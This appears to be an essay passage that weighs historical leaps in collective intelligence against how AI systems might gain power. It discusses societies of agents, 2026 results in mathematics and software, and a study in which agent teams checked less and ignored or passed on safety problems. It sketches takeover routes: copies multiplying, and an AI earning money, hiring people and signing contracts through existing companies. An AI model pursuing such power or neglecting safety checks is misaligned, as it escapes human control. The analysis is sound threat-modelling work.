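Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that it is a mistake to look for a single superior mind, because every earlier leap in intelligence produced a new kind of social unit and not a better individual brain. Primates lived in larger groups, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy coordinated people for longer than a lifetime. In their example, a Sumerian scribe kept the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the whole economy, so "the system was functionally more intelligent than he was".

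The Mesopotamian brewery tablet partly supports Evans and colleagues, since it let officials control more grain than anyone could track from memory. But someone still had to do the arithmetic, and we don't know how much the scribes understood. Evans and colleagues show that organisation can multiply what minds achieve, but they don't show that the quality of those minds made no difference.

Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from large mixed societies of people and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. An agent facing a hard problem can copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. Evans and colleagues therefore want as much effort to go into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. They think societies of agents will need well-defined roles similar to "judge" and "attorney", which make a court work because different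 people can fill them.

If this is right, the history is better evidence about the form AI's power would take than about how quickly AI would gain it. A society of a million AI agents could gain power slowly, as human societies did, or very fast, because it could add members and change its organisation in minutes. Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky was partly about whether one AI or many would grow. A society of AIs could still conquer people, as Spanish society did in Peru, although the "many" answer is often treated as the reassuring one.

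Farrell and colleagues describe today's large models more modestly, as a social technology that condenses what many people have written, much as prices, in Hayek's account, condense what buyers and sellers know. On this view, AI should change the world as printing and bureaucracy did, through long struggles over who controls it and who benefits. The comparison works well for a model that summarises a legal file, but less well for one that finds something no person knew.

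### Where AI starts

The most direct way to use the historical record is to ask which of the limits that held back early people apply to AI.

| | People in 10,000 BCE | AI systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge at the start | What their own group remembered | Much of what people have ever written |
| Adding another worker | About twenty years to raise a child | Seconds or minutes to make a copy, if a computer is free |
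| Spreading a discovery | Speech and imitation, mostly among a few hundred people | Developers can give it to every copy at once |
| Institutions | Their descendants had to invent them | They can join existing ones or form their own |
| Survival | They fed and sheltered themselves | They depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs |

Most of the limits that slowed the growth of human power in the early Holocene don't apply to AI systems. World population doubled about 11 times in nearly 12,000 years. Given enough hardware, the number of copies of a program could double 11 times in an afternoon, from one to 2,048. But identical copies would add less variety than the same number of people, and Muthukrishna and Henrich count variety among the things a collective brain needs.

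The written record also leaves out much of what organisations know, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. European explorers could see nardoo growing all around them but didn't know how to prepare it, and an AI that has read every manual may similarly lack the practical knowledge it needs on a factory floor. What one copy of the AI learns on the job also doesn't reach the others automatically. Someone has to record it or train a new model on it.

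The difference in institutions probably matters most. People took thousands of years to develop banks, courts and companies, but a newcomer doesn't need to repeat that work. Pizarro, for example, used the Inca empire's roads, storehouses and chain of command against it. An AI system could likewise earn money, hire people and sign contracts through an existing company. We can therefore learn little from the slow growth of institutions about how long AI would take to gain power through them. Institutions can also keep a newcomer out. The Spaniards had their own swords and horses to fall back on, while an AI system relies on electricity that people can switch off.

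### Proofs, software and teams in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look for the effect of better thinking alone, because it needs no crops, factories or customers. In 2013 Yudkowsky named it as the field in which only the researchers' thinking limits progress. In November 2026 the researchers Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a problem that had been open for decades. They gave a method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, in a time proportional to the network's size and without relying on chance. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas, as Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The next month an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, with a five-page counterexample. Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) describes it in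 *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

These results support the forecast that AI will advance very fast wherever thinking is the main obstacle. They count against Chollet's expectation that a superhuman mind would do little more than a clever person in the same surroundings, and they show that large models can do more than condense what people already know. They don't refute Hanson's view of content, since the systems had first learned from centuries of human mathematics. Nor do they show that AI has become powerful, since proving a theorem doesn't in itself give a system military or economic power.

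Software is closer to ordinary economic life. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reported the results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, the formula for waiting time implies that coding made up roughly 36 percent of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56 percent.

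This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, because people still have to decide what to build, test it and get others to use it. An AI system that could also plan and test would remove much of that limit, though customers would still have only so much time for new software. The finding also fits Yudkowsky's forecast, which was for small economic effects until shortly before the end. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that AI's abilities turn directly into output.

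With teams of AI agents, researchers can change the institutions while keeping the minds the same, an experiment that history never allowed. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) examined why several agents together can act less safely than one alone. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference arose because agents in teams, like people in groups, checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it on. Letting them talk in a group or criticise one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

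That supports Evans and colleagues' belief that agents need defined roles and rules. It also counts against Yudkowsky's 2008 fear that AIs would have no trouble coordinating against people, at least for the agents of 2026. The experiment measured how safely agents behaved, not how much they could achieve, so it doesn't show that better rules would make them more powerful. But the remedy was as simple as giving one agent a role or publishing a document. A company can quickly change the rules for a thousand agents by editing a file, whereas medieval England needed generations to build the offices that made people trust written records.
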